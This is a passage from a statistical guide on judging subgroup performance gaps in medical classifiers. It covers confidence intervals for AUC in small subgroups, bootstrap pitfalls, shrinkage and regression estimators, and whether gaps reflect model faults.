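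For the women in the driving study, the formula gives a standard error of 0.12. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of their AUC of 0.429 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.67. Moshfeghi and colleagues suggest that the model's ranking of women was slightly inverted, probably because many unimpaired women drove like the impaired ones. That may be right, but a model with modest real ability could also produce this AUC by chance.

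Comparing two subgroups takes even more patients. According to Hanley and McNeil's tables, each group needs 158 cases and 158 non-cases for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80. The tables apply to two separate sets of patients, such as men and women.

### Gaps that chance produces

The AUC gap is the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup AUCs, so it tends to pick out subgroups whose results are high or low partly by chance. The more subgroups a team examines, the larger the gap tends to be, even when the model works equally well in all of them.

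If the estimates are normally distributed around the same true AUC, the average gap is the standard error multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of subgroups. The factor is 1.13 for two subgroups, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. The table applies these factors to a model whose true AUC is 0.80 in every subgroup.

| Non-overlapping subgroups | Average gap with 5 cases and 20 non-cases in each | Average gap with 100 cases and 400 non-cases in each |
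|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

With ten small subgroups, a model with the same true AUC in every subgroup would still show an average gap of about 0.4, with the best subgroup near 1.00 and the worst near 0.60. The normal approximation is rough here because AUC can't exceed 1, but it is good enough to show that a gap of 0.3 between subgroups of this size is no evidence of unfairness. The influenza study mentioned earlier has ten subgroups.

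Real subgroups differ in size, so a team can make its own benchmark by repeatedly simulating scores with the same true AUC in every subgroup and each subgroup's actual numbers of cases and non-cases, recording the AUC gap each time. If the observed gap lies well within the range of simulated gaps, the data don't show a difference in true AUC.

*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large AUC gap between subgroups may not be statistically significant even when a smaller one is. Its model predicted deaths in an American intensive care unit, with an AUC of 0.97 for Hispanic patients, 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. In a bootstrap test, the model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, but the differences between Hispanic and White patients and between men (0.90) and women (0.88) were not significant. Hispanic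 patients were about 3% of the data and Black patients 9%, which may be why the White–Black gap of 0.03 was significant and the Hispanic–White gap of 0.08 was not.

Chance also affects which subgroup comes out worst. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 subgroups, scoring each subgroup with an index that combines its death rate with the difference between the two models' AUCs. The correlation between the subgroups' ranking by this index in one part of the data and their ranking by AUC difference in another part was 0.03, which is very low even for rankings that measure slightly different things. The subgroup with the highest index, cardiac patients aged 80 and over, had 581 members, still too few for a firm conclusion.

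### Wald, DeLong and bootstrap intervals

A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which it actually does so is its *coverage*. Most methods in use work well for large subgroups but fail in different ways for small ones.

The *Wald interval* is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For an AUC of 0.80 with 5 cases and 20 non-cases, it runs from 0.55 to 1.05, which is above the maximum possible AUC of 1. Hanley and McNeil warned that as the true AUC approaches 1, the estimates become lopsided, with a longer tail towards 0.5, so a symmetrical interval no longer fits. A common fix is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back, which here gives 0.46 to 0.95.

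*DeLong's method* is a way of getting the standard error from the data themselves, without the shortcut for Q₁ and Q₂. It works out, for each case, the share of non-cases that it outranks, and for each non-case, the share of cases that outrank it. In the seven-patient example that introduced AUC, the three cases outranked 100%, 75% and 62.5% of the non-cases. The corresponding shares for the four non-cases were 33%, 83%, 100% and 100%. The method divides the variance of the first set by the number of cases, divides the variance of the second by the number of non-cases, and adds the results:

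0.0365 ÷ 3 + 0.0995 ÷ 4 = 0.037.

The square root gives a standard error of 0.19, so the Wald interval around that example's AUC of 0.79 runs from 0.41 to 1.17. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the same standard error.

The *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval for AUC without a formula. A thousand times or more, it draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats, and calculates the AUC. In the *percentile* version, the middle 95% of these AUCs form the interval, which always lies between 0 and 1.

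All of these methods break down when a small subgroup has an AUC of exactly 0 or 1. The 28 men in the driving study had an AUC of 0, and only one of them was impaired. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of zero for this group. DeLong's method gives no standard error, because it needs at least two cases to measure how much cases vary. Bootstrap resampling doesn't change how the men rank against each other, so every resample that includes the impaired man has an AUC of 0, and the interval runs from 0.000 to 0.000. The formula and the bootstrap therefore imply that there is no uncertainty, even with only one case.

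A perfect AUC causes the same trouble. Moshfeghi and colleagues also trained a model on earlier trips and tested it on the later trips of 14 drivers, three of them impaired, and the AUC was 1.000. They rightly advise caution because there were so few cases. Caution is also warranted because these drivers had trips in both periods, so the model had probably already learned from the same people with the same diagnoses.

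### What happens to one-class resamples

When a subgroup has few cases, some bootstrap samples contain none, and those have no AUC. For a subgroup of 28, this happens in 36% of resamples if there is one case, 13% if there are two, 4% if there are three and 0.4% if there are five.

The usual response to one-class resamples is to skip them. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, when they tested a model that detects an enlarged heart on 22,281 chest X-rays. Their subgroups by sex and age each had more than 9,000 images, so one-class resamples would hardly ever occur and skipping them was harmless. AUC was 0.86 for men and 0.85 for women, and 0.88 for patients up to 60 and 0.83 for older ones, with intervals extending only about 0.01 on each side. They compared groups using DeLong's method and tightened the significance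 threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

Skipping one-class resamples matters in a small subgroup because it discards the resamples that show how close the subgroup came to having no AUC. The remaining AUCs come only from resamples that happened to include a case. Drawing cases and non-cases separately avoids one-class resamples, but if the subgroup has only one case, that case appears in every resample. Neither approach can show how a second impaired man would have scored. A report that skips resamples should at least state how many it skipped.

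*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a study doesn't skip them. The researchers tested two published models that look for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, in ultrasound scans from a Boston hospital. They used three test sets of about 120 scans each and pooled 1,000 bootstrap samples from each set.

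| Model | AUC for women (95% interval) | AUC for men (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SAMIL | 0.98 (0.89–1.00) | 0.93 (0.80–0.99) |
| PanEcho | 0.97 (0.81–1.00) | 0.91 (0.77–0.98) |

Both models did slightly better for women, but the intervals overlap heavily, and Feeney and colleagues found no significant difference. The intervals are wide even for test sets of around 50 women and 70 men, because only about a fifth of the scans at this hospital showed no stenosis. That leaves roughly ten women and fifteen men without stenosis in each test set.

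For Black, Asian and Latino patients, with three to eight scans per test set, every interval ran from 0.00 to 1.00. PanEcho's AUC for Black patients was 1.00 in all three test sets, but the average over the bootstrap samples was 0.82. If every case outranks every non-case, any resample that contains both classes also has an AUC of 1.00. Apparently, about 18% of the resamples contained only one class, and the calculation gave them an AUC of 0.

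Counting an undefined AUC as 0 is a mistake, because an AUC of 0 means the classifier ranked every pair wrongly. But skipping the undefined values would have given an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which is worse, because random scores on four scans give a perfect AUC between a sixth and a quarter of the time. The interval from 0.00 to 1.00 resulted from a mistake, but it reflects fairly well how uncertain an AUC is with so few scans.

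### How well the intervals work

Adu Bonsu measured coverage by simulating 1,000 samples for each subgroup size. The intervals are Wald intervals for the study's index, which depends partly on AUC, so the results are only a guide to how intervals for AUC itself behave.

| Patients in the subgroup | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91.4% |
| 25 | 92.9% |
| 50 | 94.5% |
| 100 | 95.5% |
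| 200 | 95.6% |
| 500 | 94.3% |

Coverage is about right from 50 or 100 patients upwards, since differences of a percentage point or so are noise in a simulation of this size. Even at ten patients it doesn't look terrible. But the method did much worse in another of Adu Bonsu's simulations, which tested how often it detects a difference between the two models' AUCs. In subgroups of 25 with no true difference, it detected one 60.6% of the time. The method uses the size of the difference and ignores its direction, so when the true difference is zero, chance can only make the estimate larger. Performance became acceptable at about 200 patients. These thresholds are numbers of patients, so a subgroup in which the outcome is rare probably needs more.

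In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) ran similar simulations for measures such as recall (the true positive rate) in samples of 10 to 250. The Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap were the least accurate, with coverage sometimes far below 95%. If a model detects 88% of 30 cases, the Wald interval is 76% to nearly 100%. The *Wilson interval*, which works roughly as if the sample contained two extra successes and two extra failures, is 72% to 96%.

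Anglin applies the same idea to the bootstrap by adding one or two invented successes and the same number of invented failures before resampling, which improved the bootstrap's coverage. Something similar might help with an AUC of exactly 0 or 1, but this is a guess, because the simulations concern proportions and measures built from them.

Intervals are even less reliable when the same few patients are used for both training and testing. Researchers then often estimate how much this overlap inflates the model's measured performance, subtract that amount, and build a bootstrap interval around the corrected figure. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) compares several such methods. Most had coverage for AUC that was clearly too low when there were few cases per predictor. With only one case per predictor, some methods failed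 to produce any interval in nearly a fifth of the simulated datasets. The driving study had ten cases and eleven predictors, or about 0.9 cases per predictor.

### What software returns for a one-class subgroup

When the Python function *skfp.metrics.auroc_score*, from the scikit-fingerprints library, is used to compute the AUC of a one-class subgroup, it can stop with an error, return "not a number" (NaN), or return a fixed value such as 0.5, according to its documentation. The default is NaN. In cross-validation, where a model is trained and tested on successive splits of the data, the calculation then ignores any split that returns NaN.

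According to the same documentation, scikit-learn, the widely used library on which the function builds, raises an error by default. This is true of older versions, but newer ones return NaN with a warning. The simplest way to check an installed version is to give it a list of identical labels.

When a subgroup contains only cases or only non-cases, its AUC is undefined, and the way software handles this affects the reported results. An error is inconvenient, but nobody can overlook it. NaN is the correct answer, but averages that ignore it can silently drop the subgroup from a table, so that the AUC gap covers only the subgroups with enough cases. A fixed value of 0.5 is the most dangerous option. If a model has an AUC of 0.80 in each of nine subgroups and the tenth has no cases, the software will report a gap of 0.30 that doesn't exist. The safest practice is to keep the subgroup's row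 in the table, write "undefined", and give the numbers of cases and non-cases beside it.

### When a small gap means failure

Small gaps can mislead as well. In *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball*, Yao (2026) audited a model that sorts young players into low, moderate and high injury risk. The audit used 1,000 public records of unknown origin, possibly simulated. An earlier analysis reported near-perfect results, but Yao found that a simple rule using strength and endurance reproduced the risk labels exactly. Without those two inputs, the model put nearly everyone in the low-risk class.

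Yao set aside 200 records for testing, which included 22 high-risk players. The model missed all 22 and wrongly labelled two other players, one girl and one boy, as high-risk.

| Subgroup | High-risk players | Found | 95% interval for the true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 13 | 0 | 0–23% |
| Boys | 9 | 0 | 0–30% |
| Younger players (up to 15) | 6 | 0 | 0–39% |
| Aged 16–18 | 16 | 0 | 0–19% |

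The model's true positive rate is zero in every subgroup, and the largest difference between subgroups on any of the usual fairness measures is 0.017. Yao points out that these small differences don't demonstrate fairness, since the model failed everyone equally. The zeros are also uncertain. The table's Wilson intervals allow for a true positive rate as high as 39% among the younger players, a possibility that a Wald interval would have missed because its width is zero when the observed rate is zero.

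Subgroup AUC would have been more informative here because it doesn't depend on how the model assigns players to classes. Overall AUC for telling high-risk players from the rest was 0.67, so the scores contained some information. Even the six younger high-risk players form 372 pairs with the others in their age group.

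## Better estimates when a subgroup is too small

Suppose a clinic has confirmed outcomes for 32 men over 80, seven of them cases. The classifier's AUC is 0.55 among these men and averages 0.80 in the other subgroups. The standard error for the men is about 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.80, and the clinic can't tell a serious failure from chance. It can collect more labels, merge the men with a neighbouring age band, borrow information from other subgroups, or report that it can't draw a conclusion.

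Subgroups this small turn up even in large datasets. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. It includes 2,689 women, 620 of whom are over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 subgroups by sex, age and race have fewer than 25 patients. In Adu Bonsu's intensive-care comparison, 75.0% of the subgroups defined by one attribute had adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of revealing a real difference. The share was 31.3% for combinations of two attributes and zero for combinations of three.

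### Collecting more labels

Only new labels add information about the subgroup itself. At an AUC of 0.80, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 30 cases. If 10% of the subgroup has the outcome, the clinic has to confirm the outcomes of about 300 randomly chosen people to find that many. At 2%, the number is about 1,500.

Labelling more patients doesn't correct a biased choice of which patients to label. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated this with users' ratings of chatbot answers. They sampled answers that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others and then treated the sample as random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A clinic that uses only the outcomes its doctors chose to confirm runs the same risk.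 If doctors test men over 80 mainly when the symptoms are ambiguous, the tested cases and non-cases will look unusually alike, and AUC will come out too low. The clinic can label a larger share of men over 80 than of other patients without causing this bias, as long as it picks at random among them.

### Merging age bands

Merging two age bands gives more cases and a narrower interval, and it requires no statistical model. It is the simplest solution if the classifier works equally well in both bands.

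But the merged figure can hide a difference between the bands. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examined predictions of death in MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. AUC ranged from 0.542 to 1.000. Very small groups account for some of that range, but error rates also varied within a single ethnicity among combinations with at least 100 patients. One of those larger groups still had only five deaths.

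A merged band's AUC has the same weakness as overall AUC because it includes pairs of patients from different subgroups. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) separates these from the pairs within each group. In this invented example, the classifier gives older patients higher scores.

| Case | Non-case | Pairs | AUC for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
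| 60–74 | 60–74 | 10 × 90 = 900 | 0.60 |
| 75 and over | 75 and over | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 0.60 |
| 75 and over | 60–74 | 30 × 90 = 2,700 | 0.85 |
| 60–74 | 75 and over | 10 × 70 = 700 | 0.30 |

The merged AUC is 0.67, although the classifier reaches 0.60 in each band. A team can avoid this inflation by counting only the 3,000 pairs in which both patients come from the same band, which still uses every patient and gives 0.60. It should also decide which bands to merge before it sees the results, because a merger chosen afterwards can hide almost any gap.

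### Shrinkage

*Shrinkage* moves a subgroup's raw estimate towards a value based on the other subgroups, and moves it further when the raw estimate is noisier. It changes the estimate of performance and leaves the classifier alone (shrinking a model's own parameters is a separate use of the idea). The simplest version is

estimate = average + w × (raw AUC − average), with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the raw AUC, and τ is the standard deviation of the true subgroup AUCs around their average. If τ is 0.05, the calculation for the men over 80 is

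w = 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0169) = 0.13

estimate = 0.80 + 0.13 × (0.55 − 0.80) = 0.77.

The 95% interval around the new estimate is 0.68 to 0.86. If true AUCs vary this little, a true value of 0.55 would lie five standard deviations below the average, so chance is a much more likely explanation for the raw figure.

But the calculation would be the same if the classifier did perform poorly for these men, with a true AUC of 0.55. The clinic would still report 0.77, with an interval that excludes the true value, and the deficit would not appear in the report. The value of τ determines how much of the deficit remains in the estimate.

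| Assumed τ | Weight on the raw AUC | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.76–0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.68–0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.55–0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.41–0.84 |

Teams usually estimate τ by taking the observed spread of the raw AUCs and subtracting the spread expected from chance alone. With only a handful of subgroups, this estimate is rough and can be zero, in which case every subgroup gets the same estimated AUC and the estimated gap disappears. The formula also assumes that the team had no prior reason to expect this subgroup to differ from the rest, which is doubtful if the source population contained hardly any men over 80. With more labels, the result depends less on τ and on this assumption. For example, if the standard error of the raw AUC of 0.55 were 0.03, the estimate would be 0.62 even with τ at 0.05.

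Shrunken estimates give a misleading AUC gap even when τ, the standard deviation of the true subgroup AUCs, is right. If τ were 0.05 and every subgroup had a standard error of 0.13, the raw AUCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 and the shrunken ones about 0.02, so the raw gap would be much too wide and the shrunken gap too narrow. A better method is to simulate many plausible sets of true AUCs from the fitted model and calculate the gap in each set.

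Statisticians have more experience with shrinkage in other fields. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that regulatory guidance proposes it for treatment effects in subgroups of clinical trials. In simulations based on educational assessments, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that heavy borrowing made intervals more reliable for very small groups but increased the error of the estimates when the groups it borrowed from differed from the small group. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes two precautions from trial statistics: borrowing less when results vary widely between subgroups, and borrowing only within clusters of subgroups with similar results. Neither would help much with the men's seven cases, because their result is too noisy to show which subgroups resemble them.

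### Model-based metrics

A subgroup's AUC depends only on the score distributions of its cases and non-cases. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) estimate these distributions for all subgroups together, then calculate each subgroup's AUC from them. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a statistical model that predicts the classifier's score from the patient's outcome, age, sex and other recorded facts, such as body mass index. This second model is the *evaluation model*.
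2. Fit it to all the labelled patients at once, so that women over 80, for example, also inform the estimate for men over 80.
3. Check how well it predicts the scores of held-out patients, compared with a smoothed histogram of each subgroup's own scores. If the histogram does better, revise the evaluation model or go back to the raw AUC.
4. Simulate a large number of scores for the cases and non-cases in each subgroup, and compute AUC from the simulated pairs.
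5. Repeat the procedure on bootstrap samples to get a confidence interval. Miller and colleagues reweight a single fit to approximate this step, because refitting a complex model hundreds of times is slow.

The evaluation model chosen in the first step can determine whether a subgroup gap is detectable. If scores for cases and non-cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, AUC depends only on the distance between their means in standard deviations. A distance of 1.19 gives an AUC of 0.80, and a distance of 0.18 gives 0.55. A model in which having the outcome adds the same amount to everybody's score therefore assumes nearly equal AUCs in every subgroup. Detecting a lower AUC in men over 80 requires a term that lets the distance differ for them.

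Miller and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew the right answer. In the first test, they simulated five million people with the demographic mix of the United States, gave them heart-risk factors, and generated classifier scores in six ways. They tried to estimate the subgroup AUCs of this population from samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people. In all six settings, at least one evaluation model was more accurate than the raw estimates, with the largest gains in the smallest subgroups. But when the scores depended on combinations of attributes, an evaluation model that left them out had a much larger AUC error than the raw estimates, even in some of the larger subgroups. The check in the third step detected this problem.

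The second test used 96,229 real hospital admissions of patients with diabetes and a classifier that predicted readmission. Miller and colleagues treated the AUCs in the full data as the truth and tried to recover them from ten random samples of 5,000. The method's intervals were always narrower than the raw ones, and its estimates were often closer to the truth, again mostly in small groups. Across their experiments, though, the method's intervals were slightly too narrow.

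### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues skip the scores and model the subgroup AUCs directly. They start with the raw AUC of every subgroup and an estimate of its variance. They then describe each subgroup by its age band, sex and race, with a separate term for each exact combination, and add facts such as its outcome rate and average number of previous hospital stays. A regression predicts the raw AUCs from these descriptions by choosing the coefficients that minimise

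sum over subgroups of (predicted AUC − raw AUC)² ÷ variance + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients).

The first part keeps predictions close to the raw AUCs, especially the precise ones. The second part, the lasso penalty, sets weakly supported coefficients to zero. The regression reproduces the raw AUCs when the penalty weight λ is zero and gives every subgroup the same estimate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation.

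If the classifier does worse for everybody over 80, the regression can use data from both sexes to estimate this drop and lower the estimate for men over 80. If it does worse only for men over 80, the only evidence is their noisy AUC, and the penalty will probably remove their separate term unless the deficit is very large. For a one-class subgroup, which has no raw AUC, any estimate comes entirely from other subgroups, and the report should state this.

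The method assumes that variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients, but when the outcome is rare, the precision of AUC depends mainly on the number of cases. A large group of young adults with three cases would therefore get too much weight. According to Herlihy and colleagues, wrong weights make the estimates less efficient, but the estimates still converge on the true values as all the subgroups grow.

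They tested the method on the diabetes data that Miller and colleagues had used, with a classifier that predicts readmission within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, drew 20 test sets of 5,000, and compared the estimates for 32 subgroups with the true values on six measures, including AUC. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were substantially more accurate than both the raw estimates and model-based metrics. The improvement was largest in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Its intervals had about the right coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard intervals. Model-based metrics had the narrowest intervals, but these missed the true value too often.

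The comparison may be unfair to model-based metrics, since Herlihy and colleagues gave that method no terms for exact combinations of age, sex and race. The data may also have suited shrinkage. A test found no significant difference in AUC between the demographic groups (p = 0.438). This doesn't prove the AUCs were equal, but if they were similar, any method that pulls estimates together would have looked good. The accuracy averages don't show how well structured regression would detect a real deficit in a single subgroup.

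Kawano and colleagues tested shrinkage on groups that did differ. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 labelled questions per type. Shrinking every estimate towards a common average barely helped. The largest gains generally came from predicting each type's accuracy from earlier models' results, and grouping related types helped further. With the most informative predictor, typical error fell from 0.082 to 0.059. This suggests that a clinic should look for facts that explain why AUC differs between subgroups, such as how often a key laboratory value is missing, before relying on an average.

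### Synthetic test patients

Another way to borrow is to train a generative model on the test data and use it to generate artificial patients for the small subgroups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) found that this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy for combinations of two attributes from 20.29 to 11.90. They included only combinations with at least 100 real samples, so the result is weak evidence for groups of 25, and they warn that the method may fail when a subgroup has only a handful of real samples.

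The main risk is that the artificial patients follow the pattern of the majority. If seven real cases are too few to show how the disease looks in men over 80, the generator fills in the rest from other patients, and the classifier will seem to work for these men. The team will also get a very narrow interval if it treats ten thousand artificial men as real. To account for the missing uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and measure how much their results disagree, but generators trained on the same seven cases can all make the same mistake.

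### The smallest detectable difference

Sometimes the data can't settle whether a model performs differently for two groups, and the honest course is to say so. Feeney and colleagues found that their heart-scan models performed slightly better for women, but left open whether more data would remove the difference or increase it. Readers may take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". A report can prevent this by stating how large a difference would have to be for the study to detect it.

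The *smallest detectable difference* is the true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. For sensitivity, another name for the true positive rate, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, calculate it as

2.8 × √[2p(1 − p) ÷ n],

where p is the assumed rate and n is the number of cases in the smallest group. Non-cases don't enter the formula, so a thousand men over 80 with seven cases among them reveal no more about sensitivity than 32 men with seven cases.

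The 2 in the formula applies when both groups are equally small. If the comparison group is so large that its sensitivity is known almost exactly, the 2 becomes a 1, and the smallest detectable difference falls by about 30%. Reducing it further requires more cases in the smaller group. The table assumes a sensitivity of about 30%, as Roy and colleagues do.

| Cases in the smaller group | Other group has as many cases | Other group is very large |
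|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

For AUC, the smallest detectable difference between two subgroups is 2.8 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. At an AUC of 0.80, this difference is 0.50 if each subgroup has 5 cases and 20 non-cases, and 0.11 if each has 100 cases and 400 non-cases.

Roy and colleagues applied their formula to a synthetic benchmark of 16 diseases. Because the patients were simulated, the results show how an audit behaves but are not evidence about real populations. They measured the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. The gap averaged 0.113 between age groups and 0.034 between the sexes, and the smallest detectable differences were 0.33 and 0.15. Neither gap was significant in any disease. The age result doesn't rule out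 a real gap, since the test would often have missed one twice as large. The widest gap, 0.703, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. The smallest of those groups had about three cases, so the smallest detectable difference was 1.02, which is above the maximum possible difference of 1.

The smallest detectable difference is a guide to planning and interpretation, not a cut-off. For ten of the 15 attributes in the benchmark, the gap was smaller than this difference but still reached significance in at least 11 of the 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the significance tests combined three simulated cohorts. Readers therefore need the smallest detectable difference and the number of cases to interpret a non-significant result, but not a significant one.

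### A test that adapts to group size

Flagging every gap above a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points, treats a group of ten like a group of 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a test that compares the share of favourable decisions in a subgroup with the share among everyone else. If the counts of favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the subgroup are all at least 30, the method uses an ordinary Wald test. Otherwise, it adds one to each count, simulates many pairs of true rates compatible with the results, and takes the middle 95% of the differences between the paired rates. It reports a disparity only if that range excludes zero.

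Ferrara and colleagues tried the test on criminal-justice and census data, using 20 random splits into training and test sets. For one small group, a fixed 10-point limit indicated unfairness in about half the splits, while their test gave the same result in all 20. The test doesn't cover AUC, but a team can use it for sensitivity by counting only cases.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how extreme a result must be for the test to detect a disparity. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable decisions. If 90% are unfavourable, even a group in which every decision is unfavourable needs at least 35 members. For sensitivity, if a classifier misses 30% of cases overall, it would have to miss six out of ten cases among men over 80 before the test detected a disparity. With only seven cases at the clinic, it would have to miss an even larger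 share.

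## Deciding whether an AUC gap is a fault in the model

Suppose a model predicts the correct risk for every patient. Half the younger patients have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.9. Half the older patients have a risk of 0.4 and half have a risk of 0.6. The outcome rate is therefore 50% in both groups. The expected numbers for 100 patients in each group are as follows.

| Group and risk | Cases | Non-cases |
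|---|---|---|
| Younger, 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| Younger, 0.1 | 5 | 45 |
| Older, 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| Older, 0.4 | 20 | 30 |

Each group has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a case and a non-case. Among younger patients, the case scores higher in 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs and ties in 450, so AUC is (2,025 + 225) ÷ 2,500 = 0.90. Among older patients, the case scores higher in 900 pairs and ties in 1,200, so AUC is 0.60. No model using the same inputs could do better for older patients, because those inputs show only whether a patient's risk is 0.4 or 0.6.

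A model that ignored an important symptom in older patients could have the same two AUCs, and then retraining would help. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports a real gap in a model that predicts death within 30 days in intensive care. Its AUC was 0.955 at ages 18 to 49 and 0.853 at 80 and over. Each band had more than 1,800 patients and the confidence intervals are far apart, so the gap isn't due to chance. But the two AUCs don't show whether the model could do better for the oldest patients or whether their deaths are harder to predict.

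### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable measure of fairness. Their main argument has four premises.

1. Predicting accurately for every group is the right goal. This is reasonable if, for example, patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it.
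2. The best possible model gives each patient the true outcome rate among people with the same inputs.
3. Performance in a group depends on how scores and outcomes are distributed in that group.
4. These distributions usually differ between groups, because people's health and circumstances differ.

It follows that the best possible model will usually perform unequally, so a gap doesn't prove that a better model exists. The opening example shows that the best possible model can perform unequally even when outcome rates are equal. The first premise is the most disputable, and Pfohl and colleagues say that nobody should assume it. The argument is also of little use for judging a model trained on only a few older patients, which is probably far from the best possible one.

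Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, separate these possibilities by splitting a group's average squared prediction error into three parts:

error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error.

Bias is the typical distance between the model's average prediction and the best possible one, and variance is how much predictions change from one training set to another. More patients or a better-chosen model can reduce both. The irreducible error remains even with the best possible predictions. In the opening example, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for younger patients and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for older ones.

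Pfohl and colleagues' second argument concerns data that don't represent the target population. In one of their simulations, cases had a 50% chance of entering the data in one group and a 25% chance in the other, while non-cases had an 80% chance in both. Among patients with a true risk of 50%, the outcome rate in the data is therefore 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.40), or 38%, in the first group and 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.40), or 24%, in the second. A model that fits these data perfectly will underestimate risk in both groups, more so in the second, and testing it on data selected the same way can't reveal the error.

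This bias would not distort the AUC within each group, but a bias in which entry also depended on symptoms would, as in the earlier example of men over 80.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues describe four simple kinds of difference between two groups within one population. Their names resemble those for shifts between source and target populations.

| Kind of difference | What differs between the groups | What stays the same | Does knowing the group help? |
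|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of inputs is | The risk at each set of inputs | No |
| Outcome shift | The risk at each set of inputs | How common each set of inputs is | Yes |
| Label shift | The outcome rate | The inputs typical of cases and of non-cases | Yes |
| Presentation shift | The inputs typical of cases or of non-cases | The outcome rate | Yes |

The first two apply when the inputs are risk factors, and the last two apply when the inputs are symptoms. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

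The opening example is a covariate shift, because patients with the same inputs have the same risk at any age. In an outcome shift, the same inputs correspond to different risks in different groups. Pfohl and colleagues simulated one in which a higher input value raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. A model without group as an input then has to average two opposite relationships.

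Label shift alone can't explain an AUC gap in a model that doesn't use group membership, for the same reason that a change in outcome rates alone doesn't change subgroup AUC. Under label shift, adding group membership to the best possible model multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor. This corrects their predicted risks without changing their ranking within the group.

Giving a model the patient's group also adds nothing if the other inputs already reveal it. For example, a chest X-ray usually shows the patient's sex, so a flexible model can learn separate rules for women and men without having sex as an input.

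### Comparing like with like

*Weighted evaluation* estimates how well the model would perform in the whole population if that population had the same mix of patients as the subgroup. It has four steps.

1. Choose what to hold constant, such as the model's inputs.
2. For each patient in the population, estimate the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to the subgroup.
3. Calculate AUC for the whole population, using these probabilities as weights.
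4. Subtract the result from the subgroup's own AUC.

A difference near zero means the mix of inputs can account for the subgroup's performance. The weights never exceed 1, so they don't need the cap that Schrouff and colleagues put on theirs.

In the following invented example, the two age groups overlap, and each predicted risk corresponds to one set of inputs.

| Predicted risk | Younger patients | Older patients | Weight when matching older patients |
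|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |

If all the predictions are correct, AUC is 0.89 for younger patients and 0.71 for older ones. The weighted AUC for the whole population is also 0.71, so the mix of inputs explains the older patients' lower AUC. If the predictions are instead useless for older patients, because half of them have the outcome at every predicted risk, their AUC is 0.50 but the weighted AUC is 0.63. The mix can't explain the remaining difference of 0.13.

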